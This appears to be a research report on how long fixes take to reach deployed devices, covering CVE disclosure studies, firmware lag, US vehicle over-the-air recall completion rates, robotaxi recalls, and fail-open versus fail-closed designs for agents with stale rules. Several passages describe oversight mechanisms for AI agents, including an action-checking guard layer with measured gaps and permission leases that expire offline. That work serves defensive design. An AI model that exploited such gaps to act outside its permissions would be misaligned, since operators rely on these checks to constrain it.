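*CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) covers Java libraries from the Apache projects, which other programs use as building blocks. On average, a flaw became public 2,104 days, or nearly six years, after the release of a library version that contained it. Most of that time doesn't count as patch lag, because nobody had yet reported the flaw. Once a flaw was public, the median fix took another 99 days to write, across 1,285 flaws.

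A device maker also has to work out which of its products share a known flaw. Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, tested how often makers miss some. Their system, BucketLeak, works like this:

1. It runs the firmware of routers and cameras in an emulator, without the hardware. Of 9,156 firmware images from eight brands, 3,569 ran successfully, covering 566 models.
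2. It attacks each image with 54 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of known flaws. The flaws date from 2010 to 2025.
3. It filters out crashes that seem to have some other cause.
4. The researchers compare the successful attacks with makers' announcements and public records of flaws.

Researchers found 467 combinations of device and exploit, 422 of which had not been publicly disclosed. In 260 of those, the exploit still worked on the latest firmware, so an owner who had installed every update was still exposed. An internet scan found about 1.04 million devices of the affected models.

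The researchers checked a random 60 of the 422 by hand and confirmed 47, which is 78 per cent, although the paper gives 81.7. At 78 per cent, about 330 of the 422 would be genuine. Nine of the 13 false alarms were crashes in unrelated code, and nobody had reported those flaws for these devices either.

Tay and colleagues counted 15 models that a Netgear flaw from 2017 might affect, but the public disclosure mentioned only ten, and Netgear patched only one. It had stopped supporting six of the others.

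Much of the problem comes from age. In 328 of the 467 combinations, the exploit appeared after the maker had ended support for the device. But makers also reuse old code in new products, so newer devices can have the same flaws. An Asus router that was still getting updates in December 2024 had a flaw that the public record listed only for an older model with very similar code. A robot maker that puts one AI model into several products would likewise have to check all of them when somebody finds a trick that works on one.

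BucketLeak covers noticing and writing. It says nothing about how quickly owners install the updates they are offered.

### From a finished fix to an update

A finished fix can wait for months before a device maker passes it on. *Aftershock* (2026) tracks eight fixes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Android system, until they appear in firmware for Google's Pixel phones. The median delay was 181 days, and every fix took more than 60. Most of the delay came after the fixes had reached Android's common version of the kernel but before they reached the Pixel firmware. Google is responsible for both, so a slow outside supplier was not the main cause.

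The sample of eight fixes is small and includes only those that arrived. Including any fix still missing when the researchers stopped counting would have raised the median. The 181 days also leave out the time the phone's owner takes to install the firmware after delivery.

Makers of smaller devices also have a poor record of updating software. *AutoFirm* (2024) covers more than 6,900 firmware images for connected devices and reports that makers had failed to update outdated libraries in 67.3 per cent of cases.

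Bradley and Barrera write that one vendor took nearly 1,500 days to patch a critical flaw in OpenSSL, the library that contained Heartbleed, but their source, *Capture* (Zhang, Anilkumar and colleagues, 2021), reports delays of "up to 1454 days". Zhang and colleagues took the names and versions of open-source libraries from makers' release notes for 122 firmware releases and 26 devices. Only five of the devices, from Nest and D-Link, had enough history to follow over time.

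Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at 1,454, but the number matches one of their examples. The last firmware they list for Nest Protect, a smoke alarm, came out on 13 July 2016 with a version of OpenSSL that was 1,525 days old. The newest version at the time was 71 days old, a difference of 1,454 days.

If that is where the number comes from, 1,454 days is the time between two OpenSSL releases, not the time anyone took to patch a flaw. When the firmware came out, the fix for one flaw had been available for about ten weeks, since the May 2016 release, and another flaw had been public for two years, since mid-2014. The list stops there, so it doesn't show whether or when Nest updated the library. The example does show that Nest released firmware in 2016 with a library from 2012.

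### What devices in use are running

Other researchers look at the software on devices that people already own. They can measure the combined effect of several delays this way, but they usually can't separate them.

The largest survey is now five years old. *Smart speakers, wearables and sensors*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, found that firmware was on average 689 days old in Germany and 930 days old in the EU at the end of 2021. The institute used 52 billion records from a search engine that scans the internet for connected devices, but only 175 million, about one in 300, contained anything it could analyse. Firmware age is also different from patch lag, because a device with two-year-old firmware may be fully up to date if its maker has released nothing since. That firmware may or may not have a known flaw.

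*Software Update Practices on Smart Home IoT Devices* (Prakash, Xie and Huang, 2022) analyzes traffic that volunteers recorded in 4,562 homes between April 2019 and October 2021. Programs often include their name and version in web requests, and the researchers read these from unencrypted requests. In half the cases where the program was cURL, a common download tool, the version was at least 14 releases behind, or about 14 months.

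That figure includes ordinary computers and phones. Only 359 of the 23,837 devices looked like smart-home devices, and none of those reported the latest version of any of the four programs in the study. Prakash and colleagues could not tell whether manufacturers had failed to deliver updates or owners had failed to install them.

Rodda and Mavroudis (2025) made a more recent count of industrial equipment in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*. They used Shodan, another search engine for devices, to find 68,243 industrial devices that anyone could reach over the internet. About 1,200 were MicroLogix 1400 controllers with a flaw, public since January 2018, that lets an attacker run code on them. Newer firmware without the flaw exists, so the delay is mostly in installing it. Around half of the Siemens controllers they checked also lacked fixes. Some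 of the 68,243 devices may be decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers, since Shodan recognises only familiar kinds of decoy.

Rodda and Mavroudis suspect that owners avoid updates because a controller has to stop to install one and the update might disrupt a working process. Some owners may not know about the flaw. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) adds that suppliers have to reapprove a system after it changes, and that factories keep using controllers after support ends, which leaves known flaws permanently unpatched. Owners of factory robots have the same reasons to wait.

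Slow installation of updates is an old problem. *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* (2026) cites a study of the OpenSSL flaws of 2002, in which more than two thirds of the affected servers were still vulnerable two weeks after disclosure.

*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence on AI software. Ollama is a program for running language models on one's own computer. Many people leave it open to the internet, often on rented cloud servers, so these are mostly not edge devices. The researchers scanned for it on 362 days up to February 2026 and recorded the version at each internet address. For each of five flaws, they took the addresses that lacked the fix at the start and checked them again at the end. Between 0.43 and 2.90 per cent had upgraded, between 30 and 65 per cent had disappeared, and the rest still ran a version without the fix.

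A falling share of old versions is weak evidence that owners are installing updates. For a 2025 flaw that let strangers bypass the login, the share of servers without the fix fell from 61 to 41 per cent in two months. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to turnover, as old servers went offline and new ones started with newer software. However, they could follow only addresses, so they would have counted a server that upgraded and moved to a new address as one disappearance and one arrival.

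### When some devices never update

A simple model separates slow devices from those that never update. Let c be the share of devices that nobody will ever update. Each of the others has the same chance of installing the fix on any given day, and they take τ days on average. The share of all devices still without the fix t days after its release is

U(t) = c + (1 − c) × e^(−t/τ).

Suppose c is 10 per cent and τ is 60 days. After 180 days, e^(−3), or about 5 per cent, of the updating devices still lack the fix, which is about 4.5 per cent of the whole fleet. Adding the 10 per cent that never update brings the unpatched share to about 14.5 per cent. That share never falls below 10 per cent, however long the wait.

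The table compares this fleet with one that updates twice as fast and one with half as many devices that never update.

| Days since release | 10% never update, others take 60 days | 10% never update, others take 30 days | 5% never update, others take 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64.6% | 43.1% | 62.6% |
| 60 | 43.1% | 22.2% | 39.9% |
| 180 | 14.5% | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 365 | 10.2% | 10.0% | 5.2% |

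Faster installation helps most in the first two months. After a year it makes almost no difference, and only reaching devices that would otherwise never update still helps. In the first fleet, about seven in ten devices still unpatched after 180 days will stay unpatched. Offering them the same download again achieves little, so the operator has to send a technician or let the devices' permissions expire.

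An average patch time based only on completed updates doesn't show how many devices never update. If the devices that do update take 60 days on average, a researcher who waits for all of them to finish will get 60 days whether 10 per cent of the fleet never updates or 50 per cent.

The model describes only installation. If delivery takes six months, as it did for the Pixel fixes, every row of the table moves six months later. For a flaw found after the maker ends support, c is 100 per cent unless the maker makes an exception. Some makers don't publish when support ends.

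Prakash and colleagues note that earlier studies of ordinary computers modeled installation with the same kind of curve. The constant rate is still a simplification, because careful owners update first and the remaining owners probably update more slowly than the model predicts.

The industrial controllers illustrate why the model includes c. Rodda and Mavroudis conclude that most owners of the affected MicroLogix controllers had not installed a fix after more than seven years. If c were zero, the average wait would have to be over ten years for more than half of the controllers to remain unpatched that long. Many of them will be scrapped before they are patched.

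### Devices that surveys cannot see

Internet scans miss any device that is switched off or has no connection, and most of those behind a home router. This affects the figures for firmware age, industrial controllers and Ollama servers, as well as the estimate of 1.04 million vulnerable routers and cameras, which Tay and colleagues consider a large undercount for this reason. The traffic recordings from volunteers' homes include devices behind a router, but only those that were sending data.

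For connected devices, the scans could be biased in either direction. Owners who leave a factory controller open to the whole internet may also neglect updates, in which case better-protected controllers are more up to date than the scans suggest. The direction is clearer for devices out of contact, because they get no updates unless somebody brings them in. *Automated Dynamic Firmware Analysis at Scale* (2015) warned that owners probably apply updates far less often than they should unless a device is online and has automatic updates turned on. Bradley and Barrera found update messages from nine household devices mainly when the devices were switched on or idle. An idle drone that is out of range can send the same request but will get no answer.

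A device that reconnects can skip the firmware versions it missed and install only the newest one, according to *Reliable Firmware Updates for the Information-Centric Internet of Things* (2021). It still has to work through missed root files one by one.

The size of the error depends on how many devices are out of contact. Suppose an operator has 1,000 drones, and 200 of them lost contact before a fix came out. The other 800 follow the first column of the table. After 180 days, a scan finds 116 unpatched drones among the 800, or 14.5 per cent. The true number, including the 200 out of contact, is 316 out of 1,000, or 31.6 per cent.

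Suppose that 50 of the 116 also lose contact. The next scan finds 66 unpatched drones out of 750, so the reported unpatched share falls to 8.8 per cent, although nobody has updated any drones. An operator's records can produce the same error if they leave out drones that have stopped reporting. A safer method is to divide by every drone sold and not yet scrapped, much as car recall rates are based on all the vehicles affected, and to list the last version reported by each drone that has lost contact.

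## How much of a car fleet does an over-the-air recall reach?

Cars are the best-documented case of makers correcting devices that people already own. A maker that finds a safety defect in cars sold in the United States must offer a free remedy and report how many cars it has fixed, every quarter for two years and then once a year for three more. Many remedies are now over-the-air updates, which the car receives wirelessly, without a visit to a workshop. The reports cover all affected cars, including those that are out of contact, which an internet scan would miss.

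### How the US counts a recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, tracks each recall by its completion rate, the share of recalled vehicles that have received the remedy. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives the formula:

completion rate = 100 × vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable).

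Vehicles counted as remedied include those that a workshop inspected and found needed no repair, and those returned to inventory. Suppose a maker recalls 1,000 cars, fixes 760 and reports that owners have scrapped 50. The completion rate is 760 out of the remaining 950, or 80 per cent.

Leaving out scrapped cars makes sense because nobody will drive them again, but exported cars may still be on the road with the defect. "Otherwise unavailable" is also loose. Makers report how many owners they could not reach, for example because a letter came back, and a maker that subtracted those owners' cars from the total would raise its completion rate without repairing any more cars.

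NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) gives an average completion rate of 73.4 per cent for recalls issued in 2024, the highest since at least 2014. The average covers all types of vehicle, including lorries and school buses. It excludes recalls with fewer than five quarters of reports unless they have already reached 100 per cent, so 2025 has no figure yet.

| Year of recall | Average completion rate | Vehicles in over-the-air recalls | Share of all recalled vehicles |
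|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 61.5% | 1,964,505 | 7% |
| 2022 | 72.7% | 5,226,126 | 17% |
| 2023 | 67.0% | 2,681,425 | 8% |
| 2024 | 73.4% | 6,789,628 | 23% |
| 2025 | not yet available | 4,404,887 | 15% |

The over-the-air figures include recalls where only part of the remedy was delivered over the air, and a car with two recalls counts twice. A few makers account for most of the vehicles. Tesla had 5.1 million of the 6.8 million in 2024, and Ford had 2.4 million of the 4.4 million in 2025. The completion rate was higher in the two years with more over-the-air recalls, but four years are too few to show that those recalls raised it.

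Recall completion rates are much lower for other products than for vehicles. From 2021 to 2024, eleven of NHTSA's twelve yearly averages for tyres, child seats and separately sold equipment were below 40 per cent. NHTSA says the main reason is that states register vehicles, which makes their owners easier to find. Most home robots and appliances have no such register, so if one loses its connection, its maker may not know where to send a letter.

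### Tesla's software recalls

Several large Tesla recalls now have eight quarters of reports. One corrected windows that could press too hard on an obstruction before reversing, and another corrected tail lights that sometimes failed to come on. Two others concerned driver assistance and come closest to updating an AI agent's constraints. In one, Full Self-Driving Beta could drive straight from a turn-only lane, and in the other, Autopilot had too few safeguards against driver misuse.

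Tesla sent the remedies over the air. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-702* (2022) records this for the windows, Justia's *TESLA MODEL Y 2021* for the tail lights, and RecallDex's *Full Self-Driving Software May Cause Crash* for Full Self-Driving Beta. NHTSA's over-the-air total for Tesla in 2023 was about 2.57 million vehicles. That total must also include the Autopilot recall, because Tesla's other recalls that year were far smaller.

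The rates below come from NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* and, for Autopilot, from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

| Recall | Vehicles | Fixed after eight quarters | Not recorded as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows (22V702) | 1,096,762 | 99.3% | about 7,700 |
| Tail lights (22V844) | 321,628 | 98.3% | 5,336 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta (23V085) | 362,758 | 96.5% | about 12,700 |
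| Autopilot (23V838) | 2,031,220 | 98.8% | 23,728 |

Most cars had the update by the time Tesla posted its letters about the windows on 31 March 2023. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 22V-702* (2024) shows that 67 per cent of the cars had the new software by that day, the end of the quarter, and 93 per cent had it three months later. However, Tesla had filed the recall more than six months before it sent the letters, so these figures don't show how fast the update spread in its first weeks.

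The last cars take much longer to update. In the Autopilot recall, 89.7 per cent of cars had the update by the end of March 2024 and 97.6 per cent by the end of September. Reaching 98.8 per cent took five more quarters. Tesla fixed 5,332 cars in the first quarter of 2025 and 1,858 in the last. If the gains keep shrinking at that pace, about 4,400 more cars will get the update and about 19,000 never will. In the earlier model, the share of devices that never update would then be roughly 1 per cent.

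Some of the cars without a recorded fix are no longer in use. Tesla reported none of the two million Autopilot cars as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe after two years. So the last column of the table gives upper limits on how many cars in use still have the old software.

By the end of 2024, Tesla was reporting only a few hundred more fixed cars per quarter in the tail-light recall, and 5,336 remained. A year later, NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 22V844* (2026) lists all 321,628 cars as fixed. Tesla seems more likely to have changed how it counts than to have updated every remaining car. NHTSA says it cannot verify the numbers makers send it. A robot operator would also be unable to verify its own records unless each robot signed a report of the version it was running.

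### How much of this is due to over-the-air delivery?

Tesla's recall completion rates are 23 to 26 percentage points above the 2024 average, but not all of that gap can be attributed to over-the-air delivery. NHTSA warns against comparing completion rates across recalls or manufacturers because they differ in many other ways.

Vehicle age has the largest effect on how much of a recall gets completed. NHTSA sorted recalls of light vehicles from 2018 to 2022 by the age of the oldest vehicle in each. After five quarters, makers had fixed 84.1 per cent of vehicles in recalls where the oldest was at most three years old, 62.6 per cent where it was four to nine, and 34.2 per cent where it was ten or more. Owners take new cars back to the dealer for servicing and warranty repairs, while older cars change hands and makers lose track of their owners. Tesla's tail-light recall of November 2022 covered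 cars from model years 2020 to 2023, so the fair comparison for it is about 84 per cent.

Delays in offering a remedy also lower the completion rate. Makers fixed about 67 per cent of vehicles when they could offer the remedy within 60 days of reporting the defect, but about 45 per cent when it took more than a year. NHTSA suggests that owners may lose interest after asking for a repair that is not yet available. Software fixes need no spare parts, so some of their advantage may come from being ready sooner.

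NHTSA's statistical model of completion rates can't separate these effects from the method of delivery, because over-the-air delivery was not among the 13 factors the agency considered. The agency kept three of them: the age of the oldest vehicle, the maker and the wait for a remedy. The final model predicts the completion rate to within ten percentage points for 61 per cent of recalls, so a good deal remains unexplained. GAO, which audits US government agencies for Congress, noted in *Vehicle Safety* (2024) that over-the-air updates can change what makes owners respond. It recommended regular research on these factors, but in January 2026 NHTSA had still not finished its first steps.

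Comparing Tesla with itself at least removes the difference between makers. Some Tesla recalls involve parts that software cannot repair:

- NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 22V798* (2025) covers 24,064 cars with wrongly reassembled seat-belt parts. Tesla had fixed 78.9 per cent after eight quarters.
- In NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V488* (2025), the fault is a seat belt that may come off its anchor. Of 15,869 cars, Tesla had fixed 87.4 per cent.
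- NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V130* (2026) concerns loose seat frames in 3,470 cars, where the figure was 74.3 per cent.

The software recalls therefore did about 9 to 25 points better than these repairs by the same maker. That is probably the best available estimate of the benefit, although the repairs involved far fewer cars and different faults.

Workshop recalls can reach nearly as large a share of cars as over-the-air recalls. Nine Toyota recalls on NHTSA's list had completion rates between 90.7 and 98.7 per cent after eight quarters, and NHTSA lists no over-the-air recalls by Toyota from 2021 to 2025. The best of them did better than Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta recall. Tesla is not the only maker with high rates for software recalls. Volvo reached 99.5 per cent in a 2023 recall of 27,457 cars that NHTSA counts as at least partly over-the-air.

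Over-the-air delivery clearly removes the need for a workshop appointment. An owner who ignores every letter may still get the fix, as long as the car is online and the owner doesn't have to approve the installation. It is much less clear how well this works for old vehicles, where workshop recalls do worst. The oldest cars in the Autopilot recall were about eleven years old, but makers give NHTSA only a total for each recall, so the 98.8 per cent rate doesn't show how many of the oldest cars got the update. A robot or appliance may work for fifteen years, but its connection may not last that long. Many older cars lost their connections in 2022, when US phone companies switched off their 3G networks.

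If a car misses an over-the-air update, its owner can take it to a workshop for the update. The pipeline drone has no other way to get an update unless a technician goes to it, so even Tesla's lowest rate is too optimistic a forecast for a fleet of such drones.

### When the first fix has to be replaced

A completion rate counts cars that have installed an update, even if the update doesn't work. In May 2025 Volvo recalled 413,151 cars in the United States because the rear-view camera might show no picture when the driver reversed. The first software update proved inadequate, but a car that had installed it counted as remedied even if its camera could still fail. Volvo recalled the same number of cars later that year for another update. The two recalls make up nearly all of the 837,771 vehicles in NHTSA's over-the-air total for Volvo in 2025.

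An operator of AI agents should expect this more often than a carmaker does. Engineers can test whether a camera picture appears, but a retrained model may block one harmful trick and still fail on a slight variation of it. The operator therefore needs to keep testing after the update and be able to send another. A device that goes offline between the two updates keeps the faulty fix.

If version 13 of the drone's map turns out to be wrong, the operator can't go back by resending version 12, because it is below the drone's version floor. The operator has to reissue the old map as version 14.

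UN Regulation 156 sets rules for software updates to vehicles. To get a new model approved, a manufacturer must show that it has a system for managing updates. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the European Union has required it for all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not apply it. Three of the regulation's requirements would also suit robots.

The first is a record of versions. The maker must document each approved system's software versions before and after an update, which vehicles the update is for, and whether it is compatible with their other software and parts. An identification number for the software lets an inspector look up which versions a car should have. A technician beside a drone could do the same offline with a signed list on a laptop.

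A car may start an over-the-air update only if it has enough power to finish and to recover if something goes wrong. If installing while driving could be dangerous, the maker must prevent anyone from driving the car until the update is complete. The equivalent for the drone would be to install updates only on the ground, with its battery charged and no task in progress. Car owners must also receive information about the update beforehand, including how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable.

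Finally, if an update fails or stops halfway, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The drone can follow the same rule despite its version floor, because the floor rises only after the new file is safely installed. But the drone needs enough storage for both versions at once, which is easy for a 50-kilobyte rule file but may be hard for a 4-gigabyte model.

ISO 24089, an international standard from 2023, covers the work behind an update in more detail. It applies to the maker's organisation, its servers, the vehicle, the update package and each campaign, in which the maker chooses the target vehicles, sends them the software and deals with failures. Regulation 156 requires protection against tampering but lets the maker choose the method, and Uptane is one option.

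These rules apply only to updates that reach the car. Regulation 156 sets no maximum age for a car's software, so a car that has been out of contact for years may keep driving on the last version it installed.

### Robotaxis and other fleets with one owner

A robotaxi company doesn't need thousands of owners to cooperate in a recall. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving subsidiary, drove into heavy smoke at the scene of a fire, where no cones blocked the way. It braked hard and stopped, and a Zoox employee guided it remotely as it reversed out.

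Zoox looked for the cause and for similar events, found none, and decided on 7 July to recall the software on all 105 affected vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). As a temporary measure, it strengthened its existing procedures for keeping vehicles away from fires. On 15 July, 25 days after the incident, it released new software to all affected vehicles in use on public roads. Zoox owns and operates all the affected vehicles, so it did not need to send recall letters.

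In the Zoox recall, nearly all of the delay went into investigating the fault and writing the fix. By contrast, the fix for Tesla's last few thousand cars had existed for years. NHTSA still asks Zoox for the usual paperwork, eight quarterly reports and three annual ones, in its letter *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026).

The words "in use on public roads" leave out any vehicle that Zoox had in storage. That is reasonable if the company updates each stored vehicle before it goes out again, which a fleet owner can ensure. In April 2025, after an earlier incident, Zoox sent out new software over two days and resumed service only after confirming that the vehicles had it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). A carmaker has no comparable way to keep private owners off the road until their cars update.

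A fleet owner can also restrict what its vehicles may do while engineers work on a fix. Waymo, a larger robotaxi company, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June 2026 after more than a dozen incidents in which they failed to recognise freeway construction zones or closed ramps. *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire Scene* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the problem also led Waymo to suspend freeway service temporarily. The suspension removed a permission instead of correcting the model, and it could take effect before new driving software was ready.

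These results depend on both ownership and contact. The pipeline drone has a single owner, like a robotaxi, but it doesn't come back to a depot where somebody can check its software before the next trip. Its operator can refuse to ship a drone with old software from the warehouse, but has no such control once the drone is in its box beside the pipeline and the link has failed.

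## What should an agent do when its rules are stale?

Before each flight, the pipeline drone checks its zone map and classifies it as current, stale, of unknown age or invalid. If the map is stale, the drone cannot get instructions, so its designer has to decide in advance whether it will carry on as before, stop, or fall back in stages to a degraded mode with only some of its permitted actions.

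### The case for each answer

The best argument for carrying on is that most stale rules are still correct. If the rules for the drone's area change at random, once every 500 days on average, a 40-day-old map is still right with a probability of e^(−40/500), or 92 per cent. A drone that stopped at that age would stop needlessly about twelve times for every time it avoided a mistake. Its work may also protect people, because it can't find leaks while grounded. And if a device stops when its rules go stale, an attacker can shut it down by jamming its radio for long enough.

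However, the 92 per cent figure is reliable only if the drone lost contact for reasons unrelated to the rules. A wildfire can destroy the radio mast and bring in low-flying firefighting aircraft, so the map becomes wrong just as the updates stop. An intruder who has taken over the drone has a reason to block the link. Operators also tend to revoke permissions when something has gone badly wrong, so the few cases where the rules have changed may be the most harmful ones. Stopping limits the damage in all these cases and lets the operator tell a landowner the date after which the drone will not fly.

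Falling back in stages makes sense because actions depend on different rules. A drone needs hardly any current information to photograph the pipe from its box, but a lot to cross a village. However, the designer has to sort the actions into classes, and engineers have to test the agent in every stage. The rules for the degraded mode can also go stale. If the drone is always allowed to fly back to its box, it may hit a crane that has gone up since its last update. The last stage should therefore rely on the drone's sensors and use stored maps as little as possible.

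### When stopping does harm

If a drone 60 metres up cuts its motors, it hits the ground about three and a half seconds later at roughly 120 kilometres an hour, ignoring air resistance. An aircraft therefore has to stop by landing, and the drone has to find somewhere safe to do so. The designer can avoid most of these landings by having the drone check the date before take-off and refuse any flight that would end after the map's maximum age.

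A medical device may have no safe way to stop. If an insulin pump stops, a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours, but if an agent with a known flaw keeps adjusting the dose, it could give an overdose. The pump can instead fall back to a fixed rate set by a doctor, as some automated pumps already do when they lose the signal from the glucose sensor. The patient's needs change over time, so the fixed rate also goes out of date, and the pump has to alert somebody.

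A parked robot is the easiest case, because it can usually stay where it is. But a delivery robot parked across a fire exit or on a railway crossing needs to move. If it cannot move itself, people should at least be able to release its brakes and push it.

### What current designs do

In Google Cloud's advice of March 2026, Meyer and Larmanjat observe that most systems stop when their connection fails, and argue that agents in remote places need degraded modes so that they can keep working. They propose switching to a smaller model on the device, which makes the agent less capable but leaves its permissions unchanged. An operator who follows this advice should also withdraw some permissions, since a weaker model may make more mistakes.

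The device needs separate responses to a lost connection and to stale rules, because either can happen without the other. A drone that lost its link ten minutes ago still has fresh rules. If the operator's signing server has been broken for a month, a drone can have stale rules even with a perfect link.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops by default. A layer of ordinary software sits between a robot's AI agent and its motors. The layer checks each action the agent proposes and can allow it, refuse it, refer it to a person or change it, for example by lowering the speed or grip force. It then monitors the action while the robot carries it out. If the layer itself crashes, the robot halts everything. Qin and colleagues concede that this "may itself cause failures in time-critical operations".

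Their default applies when the layer crashes, so a working layer that enforces last year's rules would not trigger it. They tested the design only in simulation and did not crash the whole layer, but they did remove parts of it one at a time, which gives some idea of the effect of failing open. With the full layer, 24 per cent of the rule violations that the researchers introduced during a task continued unchecked, compared with all of them without the monitoring part.

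Stale rules could harm people even when the layer is running. The layer uses a stored profile of the robot's surroundings, and it reacts to people coming close only if the profile describes a space they share with the robot. Across all the profiles, it detected just 25 per cent of these approaches. If a warehouse opened to staff while its robot was out of contact, the robot would still have the old profile and, as designed, would not react to people coming close.

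Small projects that give AI agents digital identities have made opposite choices. In these projects, a service checks the agent's permission against a stored revocation list:

- Ratify's *Revocation* tells services to reject agents once the list is too old. Before that, a service that cannot refresh its list carries on and marks the result as degraded. For robots and offline devices, Ratify recommends refreshing every five minutes and a maximum age of one hour, with a note that allows storage for the length of a mission.
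- Legant fails open by default. If the list is stale, the service accepts the agent's token until the token expires. A service can choose to fail closed instead, for example when its list is more than 30 seconds old.
- Clawdentity's *Revocation Model* lets operators choose either policy. Services refresh the list every 300 seconds unless somebody changes the setting.

When permissions are short-lived, Ratify and Legant differ less than they seem to. Ratify suggests permissions that last an hour, so a service that failed open would accept a revoked one for an hour at most. The choice between failing open and failing closed matters far more with a one-year permission. Legant also fails closed in its strictest mode, where the service checks a central database on every request and refuses the agent if the database does not respond.

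If the drone's charging station failed closed after an hour without contact, it would turn away every drone, including healthy ones that need power to get home.

### Weapons that lose contact

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets policy for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input, and for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. It excludes unarmed machines such as the pipeline drone.

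The 2012 version explicitly barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle from selecting and attacking new targets by itself if it lost its communications link. In this degraded mode, it could still attack targets that an operator had already selected.

The current text has no such sentence, though part of the rule remains in the definitions. A weapon designed to start choosing its own targets when the link fails would have an autonomous mode, so it would generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, with exceptions for some defensive and non-lethal systems. The department can still approve it. Pentagon official Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change" and said it prohibits no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

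The closest thing to a rule for lost contact is now a requirement that the weapon complete each attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator, and with the link down it can only end the attack. But losing the link does not trigger this rule, so a weapon may continue without contact as long as it stays within those limits.

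Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, notes in *NOTEWORTHY* that the limit on area is new. He concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". Like a lease, these limits take effect without a message. The pipeline drone could have similar limits, such as one hour in the air within two kilometres of its box.

The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and requires designers to reduce unintended attacks to acceptable levels. It adds that this does not mean minimizing risk "by never engaging targets", so the department rejects stopping as a general answer. According to Scharre, the new text also no longer requires people to be beside certain supervised defensive weapons. A person there could have shut down a faulty weapon by hand, without a communications link.

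The Department of War's *DoW Directives*, the official list under the department's new name, has entries up to June 2026 and shows no later change to the directive. Congress may add requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee finished a draft in June that would require ways to intervene and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Both would help only if an operator could reach the weapon.

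### Mines that end themselves

Land mines are out of contact from the moment somebody lays them. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed in 1996, sets limits for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. (A separate treaty bans anti-personnel mines altogether for the countries that have joined it.) Each scattered mine needs two ways to end:

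1. Self-destruction: the mine blows itself up. At most 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to do this within 30 days.
2. Self-deactivation: a part that the mine needs, such as its battery, runs out for good. Together with self-destruction, this must leave at most one mine in 1,000 working after 120 days.

Of 10,000 mines, the protocol allows up to 1,000 to remain after 30 days, but at most ten may still work after 120 days. The backup therefore has to disable 99 per cent of the mines that fail to self-destruct. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol gives no percentages and requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible".

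These figures are design limits, and mines in the field can fail more often than their makers expect. US forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. GAO reported in 2002 that defence officials put the failure rate at about one in 10,000, which would have left about a dozen mines. Clearance teams in Kuwait found well over a thousand. This count doesn't show how many could still have worked, because mines with flat batteries also stay in the ground and clearance teams have to treat them as live.

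The pipeline drone could also have two shutdown mechanisms. Its own software would enforce the lease, and its charging box would stop supplying power unless the operator renewed a separate permission. If the software failed in one case in 10 and the charging box in one in 100, both would fail in one case in 1,000, but only if the failures were independent. If the drone and the box relied on the same faulty clock, they would fail together.

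### When the old rule is too strict

An old no-fly map can block flights that are now legal. Until 13 January 2025, many drones from the Chinese maker DJI would not enter certain zones in the United States unless the pilot obtained an unlock from the company. DJI then replaced its zones with data from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and turned the blocks into warnings that the pilot can dismiss. A drone that missed this update would still not fly there, even for a rescue team with FAA permission.

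Stale rules can also allow what is now forbidden. Four days before DJI's change, a small drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles, inside a temporary no-fly zone the regulator had set up for the wildfires. A map from the week before would not have included the zone.

DJI's warnings rely on a pilot to read them and decide whether to fly. An agent flying alone has no pilot, so its designer has to decide whether it treats each warning as a ban. The pipeline drone could treat every warning as a ban while its map is stale, though this would rule out some legal flights.

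Temporary bans can carry their own end dates. If the map lists a ban from 1 to 14 June, the drone can ignore it from 15 June without an update, as long as its clock is right. An owner could escape a ban early by setting the clock forward, but that also makes the map look older, so the maximum age limits how far forward the owner can set it.

### A schedule for the pipeline drone

A staged schedule gives each class of action its own maximum age. For each class, let V be the cost of a day without the action, H the cost of a day of doing it after the rules for it have changed, and λ the average number of changes per day. When the rules are t days old, they have changed with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Carrying on is cheaper as long as

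(1 − e^(−λt)) × H < V,

so the drone should give up the action at the age of

t = −ln(1 − V/H) / λ.

If V is at least as large as H, carrying on always results in a smaller loss. The figures in the table are illustrative, and the last column is rounded down.

| Action | Cost of a day without it | Cost of a day under changed rules | Rules change once every | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the edge of the village | $20 | $2,000 | 500 days | 5 days |
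| Crossing neighbours' land | $50 | $1,000 | 500 days | 25 days |
| Flying low along the pipe on the operator's land | $100 | $1,000 | 1,000 days | 100 days |
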